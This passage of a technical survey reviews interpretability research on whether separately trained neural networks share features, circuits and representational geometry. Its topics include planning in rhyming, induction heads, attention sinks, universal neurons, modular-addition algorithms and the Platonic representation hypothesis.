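Researchers disagree most sharply about rhyming. Haiku completed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They call this planning because the future word affects the words that lead up to it. They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because Haiku doesn't always plan.

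Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the same line to Gemma-2-2B. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but the features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three model families by replacing the activation at one position with the activation from a couplet that had a different rhyme. Doing this at the line break switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). It had almost no effect in any other model, including Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters. In those models the rhyme still depended on the last word of the first line, even though activations at the line break in the largest ones also carried information about the rhyme.

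By contrast, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models and describe planning as universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters. Much of the conflict comes from how planning is defined. Maar and colleagues intervened at the last word or at the line break, whichever worked better, so a model can pass their test without using the line break. They also found that second lines written to end on a particular rhyme tend to lead towards that rhyme even when the first line is removed. Hanna and Ameisen used a different test on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They could change the final rhyme in the larger models, but the words before it did not make the new rhyme more likely. If planning means what Haiku does at the line break, most of the open models that Ma and Rui tested lack it, so its absence does not indicate a fault.

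### Parts reported in many transformers

Some parts are much easier to recognise from one model to the next. The best known is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, the head predicts B the next time A appears. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the likely next word is "Sally". The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. The earlier one adds to each token's activation a record of the token before it, so the activation at the first "Sally" records that "Aunt" came just before. At the second "Aunt", the induction head attends to the earlier position with a matching record, which is "Sally", and copies that token into the prediction. Attribution graphs miss most of this because they hold attention fixed. Haiku's graph for the prompt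 links the first "Sally" to the predicted one but doesn't show why the model attended to it.

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic examined 34 transformers, ranging from single-layer models to one with 13 billion parameters. Induction heads appeared early in training in the models with more than one layer. Researchers can identify these heads by giving a model the same random sequence of tokens twice and measuring how much each head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time. This test gives a score for every head in any transformer, so establishing a normal range would take little compute. However, Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once, so their results can show differences between sizes and designs, but not how much two otherwise identical runs would differ.

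Attention sinks are tokens, usually the first in the text, that receive much of a model's attention regardless of what they mean. The usual explanation is that a head's attention has to add up to 1, so it must go somewhere even when no token is useful to the head, and the first token is visible from every later position. In 2023, Xiao and colleagues reported sinks in the Llama 2, MPT, Falcon and Pythia families. Models broke down on long texts when the first tokens were dropped from memory, and keeping four of them restored normal performance. Gu and colleagues later compared models by counting the heads that give the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. The share ranged from roughly three quarters in GPT-2 XL to nearly all heads in Llama 3 8B. They also trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with a form of attention that doesn't have to add up to 1, and no sinks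 emerged. Sinks are therefore normal in models whose attention must add up to 1, but a healthy model with a different design may have none.

Massive activations are closely related to attention sinks. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), Sun and colleagues describe a few numbers inside a model that can be up to 100,000 times larger than the others. They hardly change with the input, and the tokens that carry them attract attention as sinks do. Sun and colleagues found them across many models and showed that they are essential, though anyone who saw one in a single model would probably suspect a fault. Setting four of them to zero in Llama-2-7B ruined its output, while fixing them at their average values changed almost nothing. In Llama-2-7B they occur at positions 1415 and 2533 in the list of numbers representing each token, on the first token and the first full stop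 or line break. In Llama-2-13B they occur at positions 2100 and 4743, and only on the first token. These locations show how massive activations vary between models, though again the comparison uses only one trained copy of each.

### What an atlas would need

Attention sinks and massive activations are useful as landmarks because software can find them in any model without a person reading labels. However, they are few and poorly placed for locating other parts of a model, whereas anatomists had landmarks spread across the brain and used them to locate everything in between. For example, finding the first token's sink does not show where a model represents Texas or its own lack of knowledge.

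Coordinates are even harder to compare across networks, because position 1415 in one has no particular relation to position 1415 in another, and layer 30 may be near the end of one model and in the middle of another. Researchers also haven't settled on which units to map. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace circuits through ordinary neurons and find them as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features.

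Correspondence means knowing that a part in one model is the same as a part in another. For the Dallas circuit, this depends on human labels. Researchers define induction heads and the circuit of Nguyen and colleagues by testing what they do, so they can match them across models regardless of location. This works for parts whose function researchers can already specify. It doesn't help with unfamiliar features, which most need a baseline, unless separately trained networks develop the same features.

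The ten models studied by Nguyen and colleagues are too few to establish how much ordinary models vary. If they were a random sample, the range between the lowest and highest value would on average cover 9/11, or about 82%, of the population they came from, leaving out nearly one ordinary model in five. The real sample is less informative because it consists of two sizes from each of five families, and related models may share data and design choices. The ten models also weren't selected for being healthy. Gemma 3 4B, which sets the upper limit for the size of the circuit, leaned towards answering more of the unanswerable questions than any other model.

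## Do separately trained networks develop the same features and circuits?

An atlas of networks is possible only if separately trained networks develop the same features and circuits. Researchers who find a circuit in one model could then expect it in the next, and would have reason to investigate if it were missing. If networks develop different features instead, every new model will contain unfamiliar ones, so finding one will be very weak evidence that a model is abnormal.

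Researchers first asked this about image-recognition networks. In 2015, Li and colleagues compared networks trained from different starting points and found that they learned the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same individual neurons. A small group of neurons in one network could carry the same information as a group in another, even though the single neurons had no exact partners. In 2020, Olah and colleagues described curve detectors, units that respond to a curved edge at a particular orientation, in the early layers of many vision networks, with similar circuits behind them. They speculated that features and circuits recur across networks in general, which is called the universality hypothesis. If it holds, researchers might one day have a catalog of circuits to consult when they interpret a new model.

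Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two versions of the hypothesis. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that models share common principles but implement them with a somewhat arbitrary selection of features and circuits. An atlas could list the parts that every network has if the strong version is true, but only the parts that a network might have if just the weak version is true.

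The answer may also differ between features and circuits, which *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) treats as separate questions. It depends on whether the compared models differ in size, training data, design or starting weights. Changing only the seed is the smallest of these changes, so networks that develop different features or circuits even then are unlikely to develop the same ones when their data and design differ too.

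### Neurons in copies of one model

The most thorough test of single neurons comes from *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), which compared five GPT-2 medium models trained on the same data from different random seeds. The researchers ran 100 million tokens through the models and recorded how strongly each neuron responded to each token. They then computed the correlation between a neuron in the first model and every neuron in another, and kept the highest value. A correlation of 1 means two neurons' activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no such relation.

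With almost 100,000 candidates, a fairly good match can turn up by luck. As a control, the researchers randomly rotated each layer of the other copy, which replaces its neurons with random mixtures of them. The mixtures carry much the same information, but no mixture corresponds to any one neuron. The score is the best correlation with a real neuron minus the best correlation with a mixture, averaged over the four other copies:

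$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)}-\max_j \bar{\rho}_{ij}^{(m)}\right)$$

Here m runs over the other copies, ρ is the correlation with neuron j, and ρ̄ is the correlation with mixture j. If a neuron correlates at 0.8 on average with its best partners and at 0.2 with its best mixtures, it scores 0.6.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if it scored above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium did, or about 1.3%. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia-160M, and it was 4.2% in GPT-2 small. They suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but they leave the question open. Pythia-160M doesn't fit that pattern, because it is about as small as GPT-2 small but has about the same share of universal neurons as GPT-2 medium.

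They also acknowledge that the threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, and the choice matters a good deal. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared five copies of GPT-2 small in pairs, three quarters of the way through training. They counted 5.7% of neurons as universal at a threshold of 0.5, but 11.3% at 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.6. The set was fairly stable over time, since more than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next.

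Most of the universal neurons have an obvious function. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, GPT-2 medium has a universal neuron that responds to the letter and, more weakly, to tokens that start with it. Others respond when the previous token contains a comma, or to medical text, or to a token's position in the passage. In the later layers, some raise or lower the probability of a whole class of next tokens, such as years. A few can switch off an attention head by making it attend to the first token, so at least some of the attention sinks described earlier have a function. A universal neuron with a good match in one of the four other copies usually had one in all of them, since its best match was on average only 0.1 higher than its worst.

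If the superposition hypothesis is right, two copies can contain exactly the same features but have few or no matching neurons, because each copy can mix the features differently. The low percentages therefore don't show that the copies have little else in common. Suppose a neuron in one copy responds to cats and cars, and a neuron in another responds to cats and poetry. If the three concepts are equally common, equally strong and unrelated, the correlation between the neurons is 0.5, which is too low for them to count as universal even before subtracting the control. If each neuron responds to five concepts and they share only one, the correlation falls to 0.2.

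It is less clear how much the remaining neurons matter. Nandan and colleagues report that setting the output of all universal neurons to zero changed the predictions substantially, while doing the same to all the others changed them very little. This would mean that about 95% of the neurons studied barely affect the predictions, which is hard to believe. Gurnee and colleagues hold that a focus on individual neurons, like their own, ignores the vast majority of a network's computation. Researchers should repeat the experiment before treating differences among the other neurons as harmless.

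### Matching features across models

Sparse autoencoders should avoid the problem of mixed neurons, because they are designed to separate the concepts before the models are compared. Researchers train one on each model, run the same text through both models, and look for features that are active on the same tokens.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared features in two small models of very different design. Pythia-160M is a transformer, while Mamba-130M has no attention heads and instead carries information forward in a running state that it updates at each token. Both learned from the same collection of text. For each Pythia feature, the researchers used a million tokens to find the most strongly correlated feature anywhere in Mamba. These correlations averaged 0.74, and more than 30% of Pythia's features had a match with a correlation above 0.95. When the researchers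 applied the same procedure to neurons, they found almost no similarity.

To judge the 0.74, they made two further comparisons:

| What Pythia-160M's features were compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 0.74 |
| Another Pythia-160M, trained from a different seed | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia-160M, with a second set of sparse autoencoders | 0.81 |

The last comparison involves only one model, so its shortfall from a perfect score of 1 must come from the instability of the sparse autoencoder, which is a problem even when studying a single model. Changing the model's seed lowers the average by another 0.05, and changing its whole design lowers it by 0.02 more. Differences between the models therefore account for the smaller part of the total shortfall. This evidence suggests that when a feature has no match in another model, the sparse autoencoder is a more likely cause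 than a real difference between the models.

However, the correlations varied by kind of feature. Pairs with a correlation near 1 were mostly very simple features, active on one word, punctuation mark or digit. More complex features, which respond to a theme in many wordings, mostly had partners with correlations of 0.3 to 0.8. Features whose best partner had a correlation below about 0.2 were usually impossible to interpret. Networks receive tokens as input, so it is not very surprising that two networks both have features for single tokens. The features that matter most for safety, such as those for concealment or deception, are surely among the complex ones, for which the evidence of a shared anatomy is weaker.

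Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether features in different models are also related to each other in the same way. For example, two models might both have features for months but arrange them differently. The researchers paired features by correlation, as Wang and colleagues did, then compared the directions of the paired features with a method that ignores rotation. The method looks for directions in one set that correlate as strongly as possible with directions in the other, and averages those correlations. Whether two models arrange their inputs alike overall is a separate question, and Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the answer can depend on the measure.

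The score was 0.70 between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and a middle layer of Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.009 when the researchers paired the same features at random. Groups of related features gave similar results. Between two small Pythia models, 24 features for emotions scored 0.83, against 0.15 for random pairings within the group. But in a comparison of two Gemma models, features for countries scored 0.39, against 0.17 for random pairings, a difference that could be due to chance.

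These scores describe a selected minority of features. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose strongest tokens had no keyword in common, and cases where several features shared one partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs. In a comparison of two Llama models, only 7% remained, and those scored just 0.3. The control shows that correct pairing matters, but not how the discarded features would have scored. Lan and colleagues call the shared features "weakly universal" and report that a notable fraction of features belongs to only one sparse autoencoder.

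*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) uses a single dictionary of features for four language models, so it doesn't have to search for each feature's partner in another model. It first translates the models' activations into a shared space, using adapters specific to each model, and then trains one sparse autoencoder on the result, without labels showing which model each activation came from. The dictionary has 32,768 features, of which 32 describe each activation. When any two of the models received the same input, they shared about 24 of their 32 active features, or 59% to 61% of the features active in either model. OLMo, which the researchers added only after training the dictionary, did equally well. Feature 19604, for example, responds to cardinal numbers in every model. *SharedSAE* (2026) also proposes one dictionary for several language models.

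This is the closest thing so far to shared coordinates, but an adapter that aligns models may also hide real differences between them, as brain templates can with brains.

### Clocks and pizzas

Correlations can show that two features respond to the same text, but not that two networks compute something in the same way. To compare how networks compute, researchers have studied networks small enough to explain almost completely. They often use the task of modular addition, which is how people add hours on a clock face, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

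After training on this task, a network typically represents the numbers as points on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, each number is 30° further round than the one before, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to get from these points to the answer.

The "clock" algorithm adds the angles. 300° + 90° = 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, the position of 1. A network stores a point as a cosine and a sine, not as an angle, so it has to use the identity

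$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

and a similar one for the sine. This requires multiplying one input by the other, which attention makes possible.

The "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points instead. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 15°. The midpoint of 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, is in the opposite direction, 195°. Doubling either direction gives 30°, the position of 1. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on a single line through the centre, and each other answer has its own line. The network can therefore find the answer without multiplying the inputs, by finding which line the midpoint is closest to, like finding the right slice of a pizza.

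The midpoint method has a weakness. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the exact centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. The scores that the two algorithms give to a candidate answer c reflect this:

$$Q_{\text{clock}}=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

$$Q_{\text{pizza}}=\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here w is the angle between successive numbers, 30° in the example. Both scores are highest for the correct answer, but the pizza score also shrinks as the two inputs move towards opposite sides of the circle. The extra factor is 0.97 for 6 and 7, 0.26 for 10 and 3, and zero for 1 and 7.

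Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart in networks that added numbers modulo 59. In a network with ordinary attention, the score of the correct answer depended little on the distance between the inputs, as the clock algorithm predicts. In an otherwise similar network whose attention they held constant, the score depended strongly on that distance. When they isolated one circle in the second network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its outputs, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Using several circles with different spacings reduced the effect of the weakness, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The network's accuracy was 33% with one circle and 91% with three.

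This looked like strong evidence against universality. The task was very simple and the training data were the same, yet a modest change in the network's design seemed to produce a different algorithm. Some networks ran the clock and pizza algorithms side by side.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later challenged that reading in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, arguing that both algorithms are versions of a more general one. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which can identify a number from its remainders. For example, 7 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. In a trained network, each circle gives a rougher clue, a neighbourhood in which the answer must lie, and a handful of circles together identify the answer. The number of circles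 needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Which circles a network uses is essentially random.

In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) went further in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*. They looked at all the first-layer neurons that belong to one circle as a group. Each of these neurons, before its nonlinear step, computes approximately

$$N(a,b)=\cos(\theta_a+\phi_L)+\cos(\theta_b+\phi_R)$$

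where θₐ and θ_b are the positions of the two inputs on the circle, and φ_L and φ_R are fixed shifts that the neuron has learned. If the two shifts are equal, the formula can be rewritten as

$$N(a,b)=(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b)\cos\phi-(\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b)\sin\phi$$

The shift φ differs from neuron to neuron, but the two sums in brackets are the same for all of them, so the group carries only two numbers about each pair of inputs. These numbers are twice the coordinates of the midpoint, and they fill a disc, the pizza, when plotted for all pairs. If the shifts are unrelated, the group carries four numbers, which keep the two positions separate and form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the coordinates in pairs flattens the torus into the disc.

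The researchers then checked hundreds of trained networks. Those with ordinary attention, the supposed clocks, formed the same disc as the supposed pizzas. This was true even of Zhong and colleagues' original published models, where two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the group examined. Only one design, which takes the two inputs side by side, formed the torus. No design formed the clock's circle in its first layer, although later layers can build one while computing the answer.

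Here, "the same" refers to the shape formed by a group of neurons. Zhong and colleagues measured a clear difference in the pattern of the networks' outputs, and networks also use different circles. The work covers only modular addition, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out, but it is a useful warning for anyone who wants to call a network abnormal. For two years, researchers had good reason to think that these networks contained different circuits, and much of the difference disappeared once they examined groups of neurons together.

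### A fixed family with an arbitrary choice

Modular addition is a group operation, a rule for combining two elements of a set into a third. Doing one shuffle and then another is also a group operation. Five objects can be shuffled in 120 ways, and any two shuffles in a row have the same effect as a single shuffle. Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to take two shuffles and output the equivalent single one, and trained others on six further groups, including two cases of modular addition.

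They propose that all the networks use one general algorithm. It relies on a representation, which in this branch of mathematics is a way of assigning a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. The network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and gives each candidate answer c the score

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

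where tr adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. If c is the correct answer, the last matrix exactly undoes the first two. What remains is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible diagonal sum. For numbers on a circle, the matrices are rotations and the score comes to 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the clock score. The clock algorithm is therefore a special case.

Each group has a finite list of basic representations, and this list defines the family of possible circuits. For shuffles of five objects, the list has six representations besides a trivial one. The simplest, called "sign", shows only whether a shuffle takes an even or an odd number of swaps, so it can rule out half the answers but can't identify the correct one. "Standard" uses four-by-four matrices and can identify every shuffle.

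Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on this task, changing only the random seed. Networks most often learned two representations, typically sign and standard, though some learned more. Three other representations appeared less often, and the largest representation, with six-by-six matrices, never appeared. Simpler representations were more common overall, but not reliably so. Chughtai and colleagues take these results as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality, and conclude that studying a single network is not enough to understand how networks in general perform a task.

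The 50 runs amount to a small reference study, one of the few in which researchers trained enough copies to count how often each part occurs. None of the runs learned the six-by-six representation. If 6% of such networks learned it, 50 runs would include at least one about 95% of the time, so the true share is probably below 6%. A network that had learned it would be unusual but not faulty, because that circuit would also give correct answers.

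Even this result depends on having identified the right family. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues analyzed networks trained on shuffles under identical conditions in 2024 and found circuits based on cosets (sets of elements that are equivalent in a certain sense) instead of matrix multiplication. McCracken and colleagues believe their own account can accommodate the coset circuits. If experts can disagree about the parts of a network with one hidden layer and a known task, a list of parts for a commercial language model will probably remain provisional for some time.

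### A list of parts or a map of places

An atlas in the medical sense needs strong universality because it shows which structures should be present and where. The universal neurons come closest to this standard. They appear in every copy, mostly at a similar depth, but they make up only a few percent of the network and mostly perform simple functions.

Relative depth is the only part of a feature's location that seems to carry over between networks. Pythia-160M has 12 layers and Mamba-130M has 24, and Wang and colleagues found that a feature in Pythia most often matched one at about twice its layer number in Mamba. Lan and colleagues likewise found that middle layers most resemble other middle layers. Researchers can therefore estimate roughly how deep to look in a new model, but they still have to find the feature's direction within the layer afresh or recover it with an adapter.

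For circuits, the evidence supports a list of parts a network may have. The induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, is a good example outside toy tasks. Wang and colleagues replaced activations along particular paths in Mamba with those from an altered prompt, to see which paths the prediction depended on. They found the same basic algorithm that transformers use. But Mamba has no induction heads, the part that transformers use for this, so someone searching for them would have reported them missing. Mamba's computation is concentrated in the running state of layer 17, and it writes the information about a token into that state one position late.

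A list of parts can still support a diagnosis if it includes how often each part occurs, since doctors also deal with features that some healthy people have and others lack. Estimating those frequencies takes many networks. If 45% of separately trained copies of a model lacked a part, a sample of five would still all have it about 5% of the time. Finding a part in all five copies therefore can't rule out that nearly half of all copies lack it. Finding it in all 50 of 50 copies would lower that limit from 45% to 6%. Researchers can afford to train 50 copies of a network that shuffles five objects. Gurnee and colleagues used only five copies of models with a few hundred million parameters because of the cost of training more, and the models that most need a baseline are vastly larger.

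## Do different models arrange information in the same overall way?

Two models can represent the same inputs as similar even if their neurons or features don't match. For example, both might have similar activations for "cat" and "dog" but very different ones for "cat" and "truck". Researchers have argued for several years about how similar these patterns are across models, and whether they become more similar as models improve.

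Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, set out a way to compare such arrangements. They measure how similar every pair of inputs is within each model, then compare the two tables of similarities, rather than looking for a matching partner for each neuron. Rotating a model's activations or multiplying them all by a constant doesn't change the result, but stretching some directions more than others does. Kornblith and colleagues wanted the measure to detect such stretching because one that ignored all of it could not tell networks apart once a layer had as many neurons as there were test inputs.

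### Neighbours and similarities

The simpler of the two main measures is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each of m inputs, researchers list the k inputs with the closest activations in model A and the k closest in model B, and work out what share of the two lists is the same. They then average over all inputs:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Here N_A(i) is the set of neighbours of input i in model A. Two unrelated models score k/(m − 1) on average.

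Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses more of the information. Researchers subtract the average activation from every activation, then take the inner product of each pair of inputs, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers position by position and adding up the results. This gives a table K for each model, and CKA measures how nearly proportional the tables are:

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K^A_{ij}K^B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(K^A_{ij})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(K^B_{ij})^2}}$$

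Four invented models with two neurons each show how the measures differ:

| Model | Cat | Dog | Car | Truck | Overlap with A (k = 1) | CKA with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| B | (1, 3) | (2.6, 1.8) | (−2.6, −1.8) | (−1, −3) | 1 | 1 |
| C | (1.1, 1) | (1.1, −1) | (−1.1, 1) | (−1.1, −1) | 1 | 0.84 |
| D | (0.9, 1) | (0.9, −1) | (−0.9, 1) | (−0.9, −1) | 0 | 0.71 |

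In model A, the first neuron separates animals from vehicles and the second separates small things from large ones. Model B is model A after a rotation. No neuron in B resembles A's size neuron (the highest correlation is 0.24), yet both scores are perfect.

Model C has a narrower gap between animals and vehicles than A. The inner products of "cat" with the four inputs are 10, 8, −8 and −10 in A, but 2.21, 0.21, −0.21 and −2.21 in C. The other rows hold the same numbers in a different order, so one row is enough to compute CKA: 47.56 / √(328 × 9.86) = 0.84. The nearest neighbour of "cat" is still "dog", at a distance of 2, with "car" at 2.2. In model D the gap is slightly narrower still, with "car" at 1.8, and every input has a different nearest neighbour than in A. D is therefore completely different from A by nearest-neighbour overlap, which drops from 1 to 0, but still fairly similar by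 CKA, which only drops to 0.71.

Two models can also score above zero by chance. If someone randomly scrambled the labels on model B's inputs, its overlap with model A would still average 0.33, and its CKA would average 0.41.

### The Platonic hypothesis and the replies

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data, even different kinds of data, are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, pictures and text are two sets of shadows of the same objects.

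Their mathematical argument concerns an idealised network that makes two observations similar if they occur together more often than chance would predict:

$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle \approx \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+\text{constant}$$

The left side is the inner product of the two activations. If every event had one picture and one description, any two pictures would occur together as often as their descriptions, and a vision network and a language network would learn the same table of similarities. Real captions leave out much of what a picture shows, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the argument holds strictly only when nothing is lost. They also expect larger models and more varied tasks to favour convergence, since fewer arrangements work well for many tasks than for a few.

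Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more tasks resembled each other more. They then gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the captions to language models, and measured what share of each item's 10 nearest neighbors a vision model and a language model had in common. Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with vision models. The highest score was 0.16, well above the chance level of 0.01 but far below the maximum of 1. They left open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement.

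Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that similarity scores can rise with a model's width or depth without any convergence. The CKA of two unrelated models increases with the number of neurons relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also commonly compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so deeper models are more likely to score high by chance.

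To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, found the highest score again, and repeated this many times. They took as a threshold c the level that only about 5% of the scores exceeded, and rescaled the real score s:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{s-c}{1-c}\right)$$

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this reduced the correlation between CKA and a language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis and regard it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

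"Local" may not be the right word for the similarity that survived calibration. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two respects, since neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. They therefore compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that join all the inputs. The share of links that two models had in common also tended to rise with model size after calibration. When they gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed between the two models, both the local and the global trends weakened.

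Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) make a different objection in *Back into Plato's Cave*. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs are the nearest 1%, which is quite a coarse group. In a small collection, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be any other car, and the closest match to its caption may be a caption for any other car. In a collection of millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption that names the same make, so the two models choose different but equally reasonable matches. With k fixed at 10, the overlap fell from 0.135 for 1,024 pairs of images and captions to 0.008 for 15 million. When k was always 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed stable. On this evidence, vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. Koepke and colleagues also found that newer language models no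 longer followed the upward trend when judged by their results on reasoning tests.

Their control comparisons are more relevant to a baseline for language models. Pairs of models that process the same kind of data kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 as the collections grew. In a separate test with descriptions of images, six language models ranked the distances within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 even across model families. So most of the disagreement over fine detail is between vision models and language models, and language models that read the same text agree far more closely.

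### Why the conclusions conflict

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues offered an explanation for the conflict. They call one test of agreement stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. Exact agreement on all distances guarantees agreement on their order from shortest to longest, which guarantees the same neighbours and the same spanning tree. None of these guarantees holds in reverse. For example, models A and C above have the same nearest neighbours but different distances. Ordered by strength, the tests form what mathematicians call a lattice. According to the lattice hypothesis, the full set of tests that two models pass describes what they share, and the earlier studies disagree because they applied tests of different strength. The Platonic claim concerns the strongest form of agreement, but its main evidence is neighbour overlap, which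 is one of the weakest forms.

Spanning trees add less information beyond nearest neighbours than they seem to, because a tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. In the models that Shi and colleagues studied, about 88% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour.

Their most consequential result concerns the calibration itself. For two models with randomly paired inputs, the average CKA is

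$$\frac{\sqrt{R_A R_B}}{m-1}$$

where R is a layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions over which its activations spread. With 1,024 inputs and an effective dimension of 100 in both layers, chance gives a CKA of about 0.1. With 400 it gives about 0.4. Neighbour overlap has the same chance level in every layer.

Gröger and colleagues took the highest score over all pairs of layers in both the real and the shuffled data. The shuffled maximum tends to come from the layers with the largest effective dimension, which needn't be the layers where the real match was best. In an invented example, a small model has a highest CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10, so its calibrated score is (0.40 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.33. A larger model matches better, with a highest CKA of 0.45, but another of its layers has a very high effective dimension and raises the threshold to 0.25. Its calibrated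 score is therefore lower, at (0.45 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.27.

Shi and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They measured each trend as a rank correlation between CKA and language model size, averaged over 17 vision models. A correlation of 1 means that CKA always rises with size.

| Language models | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
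| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In Pythia, the real scores grew faster than the threshold, so the trend remained. When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any of the four families. The loss of the CKA trend is therefore weak evidence against global convergence. It isn't evidence for convergence either, and Shi and colleagues leave the question open.

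Their own numbers need some caution. They tested only three sizes of LLaMA-1, and three models can be ordered in only six ways, so even a perfect trend would arise by chance one time in six. They had also predicted that calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum would preserve the direction of the LLaMA-1 trend, but it reversed to −0.88. Huh and colleagues clip extreme activation values before comparing them. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, leaving out this step changed the trend in CKA from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92. So even the local trend, which every side in the dispute had accepted at k = 10, can depend on whether the activations are clipped.

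### Translating between models

Similar arrangements could still be useful in practice. If two models arrange inputs alike, a fairly simple map should convert a direction in one model into the matching direction in the other, as Huh and colleagues expected. A map is needed because inputs can have similar neighbours in both models even if the models use different coordinates. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, show this with small transformers trained on artificial languages. Sentences and their translations had similar neighbours in the middle layers, even in models trained separately on one language each. But within a single bilingual model, the two languages used the same directions only if the training data contained enough sentences that mixed them.

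Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared 23 language models from five families. For each word, they found the direction in a layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They then compared how these directions are arranged in the models' late layers, and the average similarity was 0.78 (measured by CKA, corrected for chance). Part of this agreement comes from the models' final step, which turns activations into words. When all the layers before that step had random weights, the score was still 0.57.

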